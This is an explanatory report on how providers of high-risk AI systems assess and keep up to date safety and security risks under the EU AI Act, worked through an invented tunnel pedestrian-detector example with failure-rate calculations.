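# Assessing the safety and security risks of changing AI systems under the EU AI Act

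## What is being assessed, and why does an assessment go out of date?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. For AI systems it classes as high-risk, the Act requires the company behind the system to work out how the system could harm people and to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The company must keep the assessment up to date for as long as the system is in use.

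The difficult part of an assessment is keeping it up to date. An assessment covers one version of a system, data from one period, and particular uses and attackers, and any of these can change soon after it is finished. Engineers have responded with frameworks that combine evidence such as estimated failure rates and analyses of attacks, and that specify when to revise the assessment. What these frameworks must do depends on which systems the EU AI Act covers and how it defines "risk".

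### Which uses the Act regulates

The Act mainly regulates uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview page, sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. The second covers high-risk uses, which the Act permits only if the system meets the requirements in Chapter III. The third covers uses that carry only transparency duties, such as marking synthetic images as such. The remaining uses are largely unregulated, but every provider and deployer of AI must do something to support its staff's understanding of the technology.

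The European Commission's *Article 6*, a page of its online edition of the Act, sets out two routes into the high-risk class. Under the product route, the AI system must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law must require a third party to assess the product before sale. Annex I includes laws on toys, lifts and medical devices, and the Commission's overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example.

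The other route to the high-risk class is a list of uses in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, which Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, names in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, jobs, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. A provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must document that judgement and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption.

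### When the high-risk rules start to apply

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline. The European Parliament and Council delayed the requirements because technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that should supervise the rules. The consolidated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives the December 2027 date, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives both new dates.

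| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth prohibition, on AI systems that generate sexual imagery without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for products under Annex I |
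| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The postponement left the transparency duties alone, as the law firm COBALT points out in *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. If retraining counts as such a change, providers have a reason not to retrain an old model, even where retraining would make it safer. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not they have changed.

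Machinery is now treated separately because the amendment moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* shows the old machinery entry as removed from Section A. Very little of the AI Act applies directly to products in Section B. Instead, the Commission must write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, at a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, machine makers will not, in principle, have to carry out a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. How closely their duties will match everyone else's depends on how the Commission drafts the new requirements.

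### A tunnel that closes itself

In an invented example, cameras along a road tunnel send video to a neural network, a model whose behaviour comes from training on example images. When the network detects a person on the carriageway, the system turns the signals at both entrances red and lowers the barriers without waiting for anyone in the control room. One company develops the detector and sells it under its own name, and a road operator runs it.

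This system fits most naturally under point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. Since the amendment, a component fulfils a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. A component also counts if its failure would endanger them. A detector that closes a tunnel when someone is walking in it meets both criteria.

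The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) complicate the answer. On the Commission's reading, a safety component must directly protect "the physical integrity of the infrastructure". Taken literally, this would seem to exclude the detector, because a pedestrian in a tunnel does not endanger the tunnel itself. But the Commission's examples are broader than this wording. They include a system that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic, because it limits harm to road users, and a system much like the detector that triggers a "safe stop" in a dangerous condition. A platform that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering any change does not count as a safety component. The Commission repeats the traffic-light and traffic-flow examples on its help pages for the Act.

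The Commission wants assessors to consider whether another safeguard could prevent the harm, and it excludes a predictive maintenance tool partly because other measures are in place. Yet it includes a detector of heavy loads on weak bridges, even though it describes that detector as an additional safety component. So a control-room operator who also watches the screens would weaken the case for calling the tunnel detector high-risk, but wouldn't settle it.

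Under the draft, the system is high-risk only if the road operator is a "critical entity", meaning that a Member State has designated it under a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. This is the condition most likely to exclude a real tunnel. The same detector in an identical tunnel would not be on the high-risk list if the operator were undesignated. A provider may not know whether an operator is designated, because operators need not disclose it. The Commission's response is that a provider may build to the high-risk requirements anyway, and that a designated operator may demand compliance in the purchase contract without explaining why.

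If this operator has been designated, the detector falls under point 2. The exception for narrow procedural tasks does not cover it, because it closes a road by itself. The high-risk requirements will apply to it from 2 December 2027. The finer points are less certain, because the guidelines are a draft from 19 May 2026 and predate the amended definition of a safety component.

### Risk, safety and security

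The Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out these definitions with the 2026 changes marked. In the tunnel case, the company is the provider and the road operator is the deployer.

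The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It does not define harm or hazard, so this report uses the usual engineering definitions, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm is injury, death or damage to property. In the tunnel, the hazard is live traffic on a road with a person on it, and the harm is a collision. The Act also protects fundamental rights, which need their own assessment methods.

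Some invented numbers make the idea concrete. Say people get onto the carriageway 20 times a year, the detector misses 1 in 100 of them, and half of those misses end in a collision. The expected number of collisions is

20 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.1 a year,

or one every ten years. Severity comes on top: a collision at 80 km/h will usually kill the pedestrian, while one at walking pace may only bruise. False alarms have a risk of their own, which this sum leaves out. Drivers brake hard at an unexpected red signal, and a closed tunnel can hold up an ambulance.

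Safety concerns harm from failures and foreseeable use, while security concerns deliberate attacks, which can cause the same harm that safety engineers try to prevent. For example, an attacker could get into the tunnel's video network through a contractor's laptop and replace the live picture from one camera with a recording of empty road. The detector would work just as it did in testing, but it would raise no alarm because its input showed no person. The signals would stay green, and a lorry could hit a man changing a tyre. The security breach would have caused a safety failure even though no component of the detector malfunctioned, and the figure of 1 in 100 would be irrelevant to it.

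This would legally be a serious incident, because the definition, as Osborne Clarke gives it, includes incidents that lead indirectly to a death. The classification rules separate the two fields more sharply. An AI tool used only to monitor the video network for intruders would not be high-risk, since the European Commission excludes systems with a purely cybersecurity role from point 2. The man with the tyre would still die if that tool missed the intruder. An assessment of the detector therefore has to include the network that feeds it, even where the tools protecting that network are not subject to high-risk duties.

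### Four ways an assessment goes out of date

Every number in the collision sum depends on conditions that can change. Four kinds of change matter most, and they affect different parts of the sum.

The provider might retrain the model on new footage after a winter of false alarms from headlights on wet asphalt, and send out an update that halves them. But training can alter parameters throughout the network, so the new version may detect a child, or a person crouching behind a car, less often than the old one did. The miss rate of 1 in 100 was measured on the old version. The new one may be better on average but worse at detecting people in dark clothing, and the provider can't know without new tests. The Act's definition of an AI system also covers systems that "exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A detector that kept learning in the tunnel would pose the same problem continuously, with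 no release dates around which to schedule tests. Whether an update legally counts as a substantial modification is a separate question.

The surroundings may change while the software stays the same. The operator replaces yellow sodium lamps with white LEDs, grime builds up on the lenses, and road workers switch to protective clothing of a different colour. The pictures drift away from those in the original tests, and the miss rate changes. Retraining a model produces a new version number, but drift leaves no such record. In a tunnel, drift can be hard to spot even for an operator who is looking for it, because if the detector misses someone who then walks out unhurt, the miss may never be logged.

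A change of use can raise the risk without changing the miss rate. The provider's assessment covers the system's intended purpose, which includes the context and conditions of use in the instructions. Suppose the instructions assume that someone in the control room also watches the screens, and that after two quiet years the road operator gives that person other work. The detector still misses 1 in 100, but with nobody to notice the misses, the share that end in a collision might rise from a half to four-fifths, and the expected number of collisions from 0.1 to 0.16 a year. A change of use can also change the system's legal class. A camera system that only counts vehicles for traffic statistics is not a safety component, but it can become one if an operator connects its output to the barriers, because its failure would then endanger people.

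Finally, attackers can make an assessment obsolete even if the model, the tunnel and its use stay the same. Someone may discover a flaw in the cameras' software a year after the tests, or publish a printed pattern that hides its wearer from the network. Failure rates from ordinary operation are a poor guide to this risk because ordinary inputs arrive more or less by chance, whereas an attacker chooses the input. For an intruder who can replay a recording of empty road whenever he likes, the miss rate is close to 1.

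One of these changes can also lead to another. New lamps cause drift, so the provider collects footage under the new lighting and retrains the model. Collecting that footage gives an attacker a chance to add misleading examples to the training data. A fixed annual review might come ten months after the update that mattered. Assessors therefore need to reassess after a new model version, a change of lighting, a published attack or a change in staffing, as well as on fixed dates.

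### Two meanings of "dynamic"

Writers on this subject often call for "dynamic" risk assessment, and they use the word for two rather different activities.

One approach is to revise the assessment over the system's lifecycle. After an update, an incident or a set interval, people return to the assessment, look at the new evidence, and decide whether the risk is still acceptable. This takes days or months and produces a new judgement about the whole system. The Act requires this approach. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which reproduces the text on risk management, describes "a continuous iterative process" that runs through the entire lifecycle, with regular review and updating.

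The other is moment-to-moment estimation during operation, in which software calculates the risk under current conditions and acts on the result. If smoke lowers the contrast of the pictures, or a camera fails while traffic is dense, the tunnel system could raise its estimate within seconds, cut the speed limit and call the control room. When the smoke clears, the estimate would fall again. Article 9 does not require this kind of estimation, though a provider could well adopt it as one of the risk-reduction measures the article does require.

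A system can have regular reviews of its assessment without a moment-to-moment estimate, or the reverse. A provider may review its paperwork every quarter but have no way to detect smoke, while a detector may adjust to smoke every second using a formula that nobody has checked since the lamps changed. The two work better together. The moment-to-moment estimate can handle one smoky night without any change to the assessment. But if the logs show forty such nights in a year and the provider had assumed five, the assessment was wrong about the tunnel and somebody has to revise it.

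## What kind of risk assessment does the Act require?

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management system, meaning a documented procedure for finding risks, reducing them and deciding whether what remains is acceptable. The article sets out the steps in some detail but gives no numerical limit for acceptable risk. The provider of the tunnel detector would therefore have to decide how many collisions a year are too many and defend that decision to an authority.

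### The steps of Article 9

The provider starts by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights in its intended use. In the tunnel, the system could miss a pedestrian or raise a false alarm that makes drivers brake hard. It could also interfere with privacy, since the cameras film everyone who drives through.

Next the provider estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and evaluates whether the risk is too high. This step also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose, but which the provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a control-room operator might mute the detector's alarm at night because it goes off too often.

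Once the system is in use, the provider evaluates any further risks that appear in post-market monitoring data. That data would include the forty smoky nights.

The provider then adopts "appropriate and targeted" measures, which probably have to address the risks found in any of the steps. The European Commission's edition of the article ties the measures to the risks found in the first step, which mentions only intended use. Read alone, this would let a provider estimate the risk of a muted alarm and do nothing about it. But paragraph 5 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" in any of the steps.

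Finally, both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system must be "judged to be acceptable". Throughout, the provider must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. For example, a child takes up fewer pixels than an adult, so the average miss rate for all pedestrians could hide a much higher rate for children.

### Which risks a provider may leave out

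Paragraph 3 limits these requirements to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the design of the system or by supplying adequate technical information. For example, if the tunnel has no lay-bys, drivers who break down will stop in the lane. The provider need not manage that risk, because no change to the detector would prevent them from stopping there.

The exclusion doesn't cover risks that the provider can reduce with a warning, because a warning is technical information. The provider can't stop the road operator from giving the control-room staff other work, but it can state in the instructions that the detector's safety figures depend on someone watching the screens. The risk that nobody is watching therefore stays within Article 9.

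An authority could contest a provider's decision to exclude a risk. Suppose the provider had left out the replayed recording of empty road because the operator runs the video network. The detector could have been designed to check a signed time stamp on every frame. That is a design measure, and the provider would struggle to explain why it was unreasonable. A sensible provider would list each risk it excludes and give the reason.

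### Thresholds set before the tests

Paragraph 8 requires the provider to test the system before it goes on sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. A metric is a quantity to measure, such as the share of people on the carriageway whom the detector misses. A probabilistic threshold is a limit on a probability, such as no more than 1 in 100.

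Setting the threshold before testing stops the provider from choosing one to suit the result. If the detector misses 1.4% of people in testing, a provider that recorded no threshold beforehand can claim that 1.5% was always acceptable, but if a dated test plan sets the limit at 1%, the detector has failed. An authority can confirm that the limit came first by comparing the dates of the plan and the test.

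The paragraph does not specify whether the measured rate must fall below the threshold or whether the provider must show, at a stated confidence level, that the true rate does. If the detector misses 2 people in 300 staged crossings, the measured miss rate is 0.67%, but the true rate could plausibly be 2%.

It also leaves the unit open. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, illustrate the problem with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain can mean that it rained on 40% of similar days, or that it will rain for 40% of today. The second reading makes rain at some point today almost certain. In the tunnel, the 0.1 collisions a year can appear in several ways:

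- one collision for every 200 people who get onto the carriageway
- one for every 100 million vehicles, if ten million drive through each year
- about an 86% chance of at least one collision in 20 years

All three figures describe the same detector, and a provider who reported only the figure per vehicle would make it look extremely safe. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under more than one interpretation, which in this case would take the provider almost no extra work.

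### How the draft standard turns Article 9 into a procedure

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, prEN 18228, that turns Article 9 into a working procedure. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), may still change. It adapts methods that manufacturers have used for decades to manage product safety risks.

The provider's management first adopts a policy for setting acceptability criteria, which are the tests that a residual risk must pass. The draft has separate processes for setting the criteria for individual risks and for the overall residual risk. The criteria must be objective, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The tunnel provider might accept at most one collision caused by missed detections in 50 years, or 0.02 a year, but it could not determine from the draft whether that limit is strict enough.

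The provider then traces how each hazard could lead to harm. A hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to the hazard. Between the hazard and that situation comes a risk scenario, roughly the course of events that leads from one to the other. For the tunnel, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Hazard | Risk scenario | Hazardous situation | Harm |
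|---|---|---|---|
| Moving traffic | A driver gets out to change a tyre and the detector misses him | He is on the carriageway and the signals are green | Death or injury in a collision |
| Sudden red signal | The detector mistakes a reflection for a person | Drivers brake hard with others close behind | Injury in a rear-end collision |
| Attack on the video network | An intruder replays a recording of empty road | A person is on the carriageway and the detector cannot see her | Death or injury in a collision |
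| Stored video | The provider keeps footage for retraining | Staff can look up who drove through and when | Interference with privacy |

The table includes the attack because *AI Risk Management* states in a note that a cyber threat can itself be a hazard. A provider following the draft therefore can't leave security to a separate team with a separate document. The draft also counts interference with a fundamental right as harm. It counts damage to property only if the damage can lead to injury or to such interference, so it covers less property damage than the usual engineering definition of harm.

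The numbers in the collision sum correspond to steps in this chain. Multiplying 20 people a year by a miss rate of 1 in 100 gives 0.2 hazardous situations a year with the signals green. Half of these do not end in a collision, because a driver stops in time or the pedestrian gets out of the way. The draft counts this possibility of avoiding harm as part of the probability.

At 0.1 collisions a year, the detector has five times the provider's limit of 0.02. According to *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association VDE, the draft requires the provider to reduce the risk first through safe design, then through protective measures, and last through user information and training. Article 9 already seems to put design first, since it reserves protective measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate, although VDE considers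 the order an addition to the article.

Say the provider adds thermal cameras as a design measure and cuts the misses to 1 in 500. The expected number of collisions falls to 0.02 a year, which just meets the criterion. As a protective measure, the system then lowers the speed limit whenever the picture is poor, which is when most misses happen. If only a quarter of misses now end in a collision, the result is

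20 × 0.002 × 0.25 = 0.01 a year.

Instructions to clean the lenses every month would come last, because they work only if somebody follows them.

The provider must judge the overall residual risk separately, partly because a measure against one risk can increase another. Article 9 requires the provider to consider such interactions between measures. Suppose the provider makes the detector more sensitive, which cuts collisions with pedestrians from 0.01 to 0.005 a year. False alarms rise from 10 to 40 a year, and 1 in 400 of them injures someone in a rear-end collision, so those injuries rise from 0.025 to 0.1 a year. The total number of harmful collisions triples, from 0.035 to 0.105 a year. The new ones are mostly less severe, so the total alone isn't enough to judge whether the change was a mistake.

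According to VDE, the provider may not sell the system if the overall residual risk is unacceptable. If it is acceptable, the provider records the remaining risks and describes them in the instructions for use. The provider then reviews the assessment once before the system goes on sale and regularly afterwards, using information such as the system's logs. If the road operator changed the lamps, the provider would have to check whether the figure of 1 in 500 still holds. The draft also provides for updating the acceptability criteria, so a later review could tighten the limit of one collision in 50 years.

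### How far must the provider reduce a risk?

Even after a provider meets its own criterion, paragraph 5 requires it to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design. Engineers can nearly always add another sensor, so the provider needs to know whether it may stop when the next one costs too much.

The Commission originally proposed that risks be reduced "as far as possible", a phrase from the EU's medical device rules. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes the effects of the Commission's strict interpretation of that phrase for medical devices. In 2010, the Commission objected to a medical device standard that let manufacturers weigh costs. The industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported that manufacturers no longer knew when they had reduced risks enough. Some consultants advised their clients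 to keep the cost calculations in a separate document.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted a test of reasonableness instead. As in negligence law, the assessor would weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and how much less useful it would make the system. They also suggested "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a criterion from safety engineering that lets a provider skip a measure only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

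The legislators adopted only some of the proposed wording on reasonableness. The phrase "as far as technically feasible" came from Parliament, and the limit to risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce came from the Council. But the legislators left out Parliament's wording that risks must be "reasonably judged" acceptable, and its proposal to weigh measures against the system's benefits.

In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (*European Journal of Risk Regulation*, 2026), Teichmann nonetheless reads ALARP into the final text. On this reading, the provider must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate, and must be able to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The acceptable level falls over time as better techniques make more reduction practicable. This rule would be workable, and the references to reasonable and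 appropriate measures give it some support. But Article 9 contains no test of gross disproportion, and a court could infer from the omission of Parliament's wording that cost matters less than Teichmann thinks.

The difference could decide what the tunnel provider has to install. Suppose laser scanners would halve the remaining collisions, from 0.01 to 0.005 a year, and cost €40,000 a year, or €8 million for each collision prevented. On the strict reading, the provider must fit the scanners because they are technically feasible. On Teichmann's reading, the provider may document the cost and argue that it is grossly disproportionate. An authority could then dispute the price or the estimated benefit, or point out that competing detectors already come with scanners. The last objection would be hard to answer because the draft standard treats generally accepted good practice as the state of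 the art.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

Paragraph 5 does not specify who must judge the residual risk acceptable. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the paragraph into questions for the provider, including "How do you define 'acceptable residual risk'?", and asks for reasons for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider has to answer without a legal definition, since, as *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) points out, neither the Act nor the American NIST risk management framework defines "acceptable".

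The draft standard defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", but the provider sets the criteria. A company that makes tunnel cameras must therefore judge what level of risk society accepts, and it saves money if it judges leniently.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared that standards bodies, whose members come largely from the technology industry and have little experience of human rights, would decide how much risk is acceptable. They quote the Commission's earlier view that judging acceptable risk is "an eminently political responsibility", and they wanted regulators to give guidance and affected people to have a say. The draft sets no level of acceptable risk, which avoids giving the decision to a committee but leaves it to the provider rather than to anyone with a political mandate.

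The practical case for this is that no single number would suit a tunnel detector, an exam-marking system and a tool for assessing asylum claims, and that the provider knows its own system best. But two companies could both follow the procedure and sell identical detectors, one with a limit of one collision in 50 years and the other with a limit of one in 10. The draft partly addresses this problem through consultation, which it describes as useful for setting criteria and evaluating risks.

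People outside the industry also want more say over the standards. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) announced an investigation into how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness in adopting them. A civil society organisation had complained that the standards bodies need not publish information about the people who draft them.

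For the tunnel, the provider would have to record why it chose a limit of one collision in 50 years. It might compare this limit with the accident record of tunnels where people watch the screens, and report what the emergency services and a disability organisation thought of the limit. An authority could object that the provider consulted only its customer, or that the limit matched what the detector could already do.

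### Can a provider measure a risk to a fundamental right?

Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, observe that nobody had used harmonised standards and the CE mark to attest compliance with fundamental rights before the AI Act. Engineers had few existing methods to draw on. StandICT.eu's *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on a standardisation forum, says that there are many ways to set an acceptable level of risk to health but that such methods are lacking for fundamental rights, and asks readers for suggestions.

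One objection to measurement is that benefits typically cannot make up for infringing a right. The forum post gives the example of a student whom a system wrongly rejects, and who is no better off because it admitted others correctly. The draft standard partly reflects this objection by distinguishing absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows to be limited under certain conditions. It makes little sense to set an acceptable rate of infringement above zero for an absolute right. If a qualified right such as privacy is at stake, the provider must show that the legal conditions are met, and a low probability of infringement does not show that.

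Gasiola and colleagues think that measurement and rights can be compatible. They accept that money is the wrong unit for freedom of expression or the rule of law, although courts sometimes award money for a violation. An EU court, for example, ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. They propose an ordinal scale instead, which ranks interferences from low to very high without measuring how much worse one is than another. Courts already make such rankings when they decide that one right outweighs another.

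A scale of this kind helps to set priorities, but it can't simply replace the severity figure in a calculation. If "high" is 3 and "low" is 1, multiplying these numbers by probabilities assumes that a high interference is three times as bad as a low one, but the scale only ranks it as worse.

In the tunnel example, the provider could rate the privacy risk from stored video as medium and reduce it by deleting footage after a day unless there was an incident. An authority could contest that rating. It could also reject the lack of complaints from drivers as evidence of low risk, because under the draft a system can interfere with a person's right to privacy without the person noticing or losing anything.

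Discrimination is easier to measure, up to a point. If the detector misses 1 in 500 people on foot but 1 in 50 wheelchair users, the provider can measure and publish the difference, but it still has to decide whether the difference is lawful. A low average miss rate would not settle that question, because wheelchair users are too few to affect the average much.

### The severity-first proposal

The Act's definition of risk does not specify how to combine probability and severity. The obvious method is expected risk, which multiplies the probability P of each harmful event E by its severity s and adds up the results:

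expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E).

Gasiola and colleagues object that multiplying severity by likelihood can make a catastrophe look minor if it is rare enough. Suppose the provider rates a minor injury from sudden braking at severity 1 and expects one every 10 years. It rates a pile-up with a fire at severity 500 and expects one every 10,000 years. The minor injuries score 0.1 and the pile-up scores 0.05, so the provider would deal with the minor injuries first.

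They propose looking at severity first and estimating probability only for harms above a severity threshold. They would also weigh the system's benefits and the burden of regulation. They believe the Act already works this way. It bans some practices because their effects are severe, and it lists other uses with severe effects as high-risk, though a provider may then exempt a system that poses no significant risk.

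All of this evidence comes from the rules for classifying systems. Article 9 puts neither component first, so a provider need not follow the proposal when it manages risks. Following it would make little difference to the main risk in the tunnel, because a pedestrian's death is above any plausible severity threshold and the provider would still have to estimate how often the detector misses people. The proposal would matter for the fire, which the provider could no longer dismiss just because it is rare.

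The provider would have to record a severity grade for every harm before considering its probability, and an authority could dispute the grades. For example, if the provider had assumed that only one person would be on the carriageway at a time, the authority might ask about a broken-down coach with forty passengers.

### "Risk hacking"

A provider who chooses how to calculate risk can pick the method that gives the lowest result. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". They worry mainly about companies using it to keep a system out of the high-risk class, but they also warn about it in risk management under Article 9.

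The clearest example is a provider that avoids collecting data. If it estimates probability only from past frequency, it assigns zero probability, and therefore zero risk, to any harm it has never observed. The fewer tests it runs, the more harms it misses.

Suppose the tunnel provider stages 12 crossings and the detector catches all 12. The observed miss rate is zero, which gives an estimate of zero collisions a year. A statistician could instead start by assuming that every miss rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely, then update on the 12 successes. This gives an estimated miss rate of 1 in 14, or about 0.7 collisions a year. Neither figure is a good guide to the tunnel, because 12 crossings are too few to estimate the miss rate well. With either method, a careful statistician would report how high the miss rate could still be. Gasiola and colleagues mention the upper end of the range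 of plausible values as the cautious choice.

An authority could reject the provider's zero without running its own test, because the number of crossings should be in the test report. It would be harder to spot a provider who ran many tests but staged them all in good light. The provider has the same incentive after the sale, when it decides how much footage to check for missed pedestrians. An authority could ask how the provider selected the footage, and whether anyone checked footage from nights when the detector raised no alarm.

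## How can the failure rate of an AI component be estimated?

The tunnel provider's 12 staged crossings without a miss showed very little, because a detector that misses one person in five would still pass such a test about 7% of the time. To support a claim of a low failure rate, a provider needs far more tests, and they have to resemble real use. The number of tests needed is simple to calculate, but making them resemble real use is harder, and recent methods for AI components are mostly aimed at that problem.

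### What to count

Some systems, such as fire alarms, have to act only on certain occasions, called demands. For these systems, engineers usually estimate the probability of failure on demand, written p. This is the chance that the system fails to act correctly on a demand picked at random from those it will meet in use.

In the tunnel, a demand occurs when a person gets onto the carriageway, and the detector fails if the signals are still green a few seconds later. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest counting calls to an AI algorithm rather than measuring calendar time. For a video detector, counting calls would make the evidence look much stronger than it is, because at 25 frames a second the detector processes 3,000 frames in two minutes, and nearly all of them show the same stretch of road in the same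 light. The detector can also miss a person in several frames and still close the tunnel in time.

The provider needs to count false alarms separately, because they happen when nobody is on the road. It would probably report them per year of operation.

### How many tests without a failure are enough?

If each demand fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The usual convention is to find the p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, and to take that value as the upper limit:

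(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

At 95% confidence, 300 crossings without a miss therefore support a miss rate below about 1%. To support a rate below 0.1%, the provider needs 2,995 crossings without a miss. The 12 crossings support only a rate below 22%.

The 95% confidence level describes the test rather than the individual detector. A detector that misses at least 1 in 1,000 people has at most a 5% chance of passing. Once a detector has passed, the probability that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

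Good detectors can fail this test too. A detector that misses 1 in 2,000 people, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 crossings without a miss. A provider who expects an occasional miss can decide in advance to run about 4,740 crossings and allow one. At a target of 1 in 1,000, allowing for a single miss therefore adds less than 60% to the number of crossings, although Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call the number of tests needed once failures occur "astronomical". However, the provider can't switch to the longer test after seeing a miss in the shorter one, because that would give a bad detector two chances to pass.

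Bloomfield and Rushby are more convincing about what valid statistical testing requires. The tester must draw the tests at random from the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs the system receives in use, and must reproduce the real surroundings. That is difficult even for crossings staged in the tunnel itself, because the actors will mostly walk or stand, while some of the people the detector has to find will be lying on the tarmac after a crash.

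The assessor also has to judge correctly whether each test succeeded. This is easy for a staged crossing but can be difficult for records from real operation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that makes a self-driving car brake when it predicts danger. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. The assessor has to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on the simulation.

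### The same detector in more smoke

Say the tests show that the detector misses 0.0005 of the people on the road in clear air, or 1 in 2,000, and 0.01 in smoke or glare, or 1 in 100. If 90% of the people who get onto the carriageway do so in clear air, the overall miss rate is

0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00145.

Then a diversion sends more old lorries through the tunnel, and the new lamps reflect off the wet road. Now 30% of these people appear in smoke or glare, and the miss rate is

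0.7 × 0.0005 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.00335.

The failure rate has more than doubled, although nobody has changed the model. The provider's limit of one collision in 50 years allowed a miss rate of at most 0.002. The detector stays within that limit only while smoke or glare affects fewer than about 16% of the people it must detect.

The weights in this sum are shares of people, so the provider would get them wrong by using shares of time. Smoke might fill the tunnel for 1% of the year. But a burning car both produces smoke and causes people to get out of their cars, so far more than 1% of the people on the carriageway could be there in smoke.

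A single overall test does not show this dependence. Of 2,995 crossings in the original mix, only about 300 take place in smoke or glare. If the detector misses nobody, the provider can conclude that the overall miss rate is below 0.001, but the results are still compatible with a miss rate of 0.01 in smoke. For the new mix, the same results support only an upper limit of 0.003 on the overall miss rate.

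The provider could instead test the two conditions separately. It would need 5,990 crossings without a failure in clear air to support a rate below 0.0005, and 299 in smoke or glare to support a rate below 0.01. That is more than twice as many tests, and the chance that both limits hold, in the sense used above, is closer to 90% than 95%. But the provider could then recalculate the overall failure rate whenever the mix of conditions changes, without closing the tunnel for more tests.

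### The Reliability Assessment Model

Dividing the inputs into two conditions is crude, because thin smoke at noon and thick smoke at night pose different problems for a camera. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) divides them much more finely. Its method, the Reliability Assessment Model, was first published in a 2021 preprint, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*. The method estimates the probability that a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category, gets a randomly chosen input wrong.

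The assessor starts by dividing the space of possible input images into small cells. Each point in this space is a full set of pixel values, so neighbouring points are nearly identical images. Each cell has to be small enough that every image in it has the same correct answer. The assessor then uses a sample of operational data to estimate how often an input falls in each cell.

Next comes the failure probability within each cell, which the assessor estimates from robustness evidence, for example by altering a picture slightly many times and counting the wrong answers. Finally, the assessor weights the cells by how often they occur and adds them up:

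failure probability = Σ (probability of cell i) × (failure probability in cell i).

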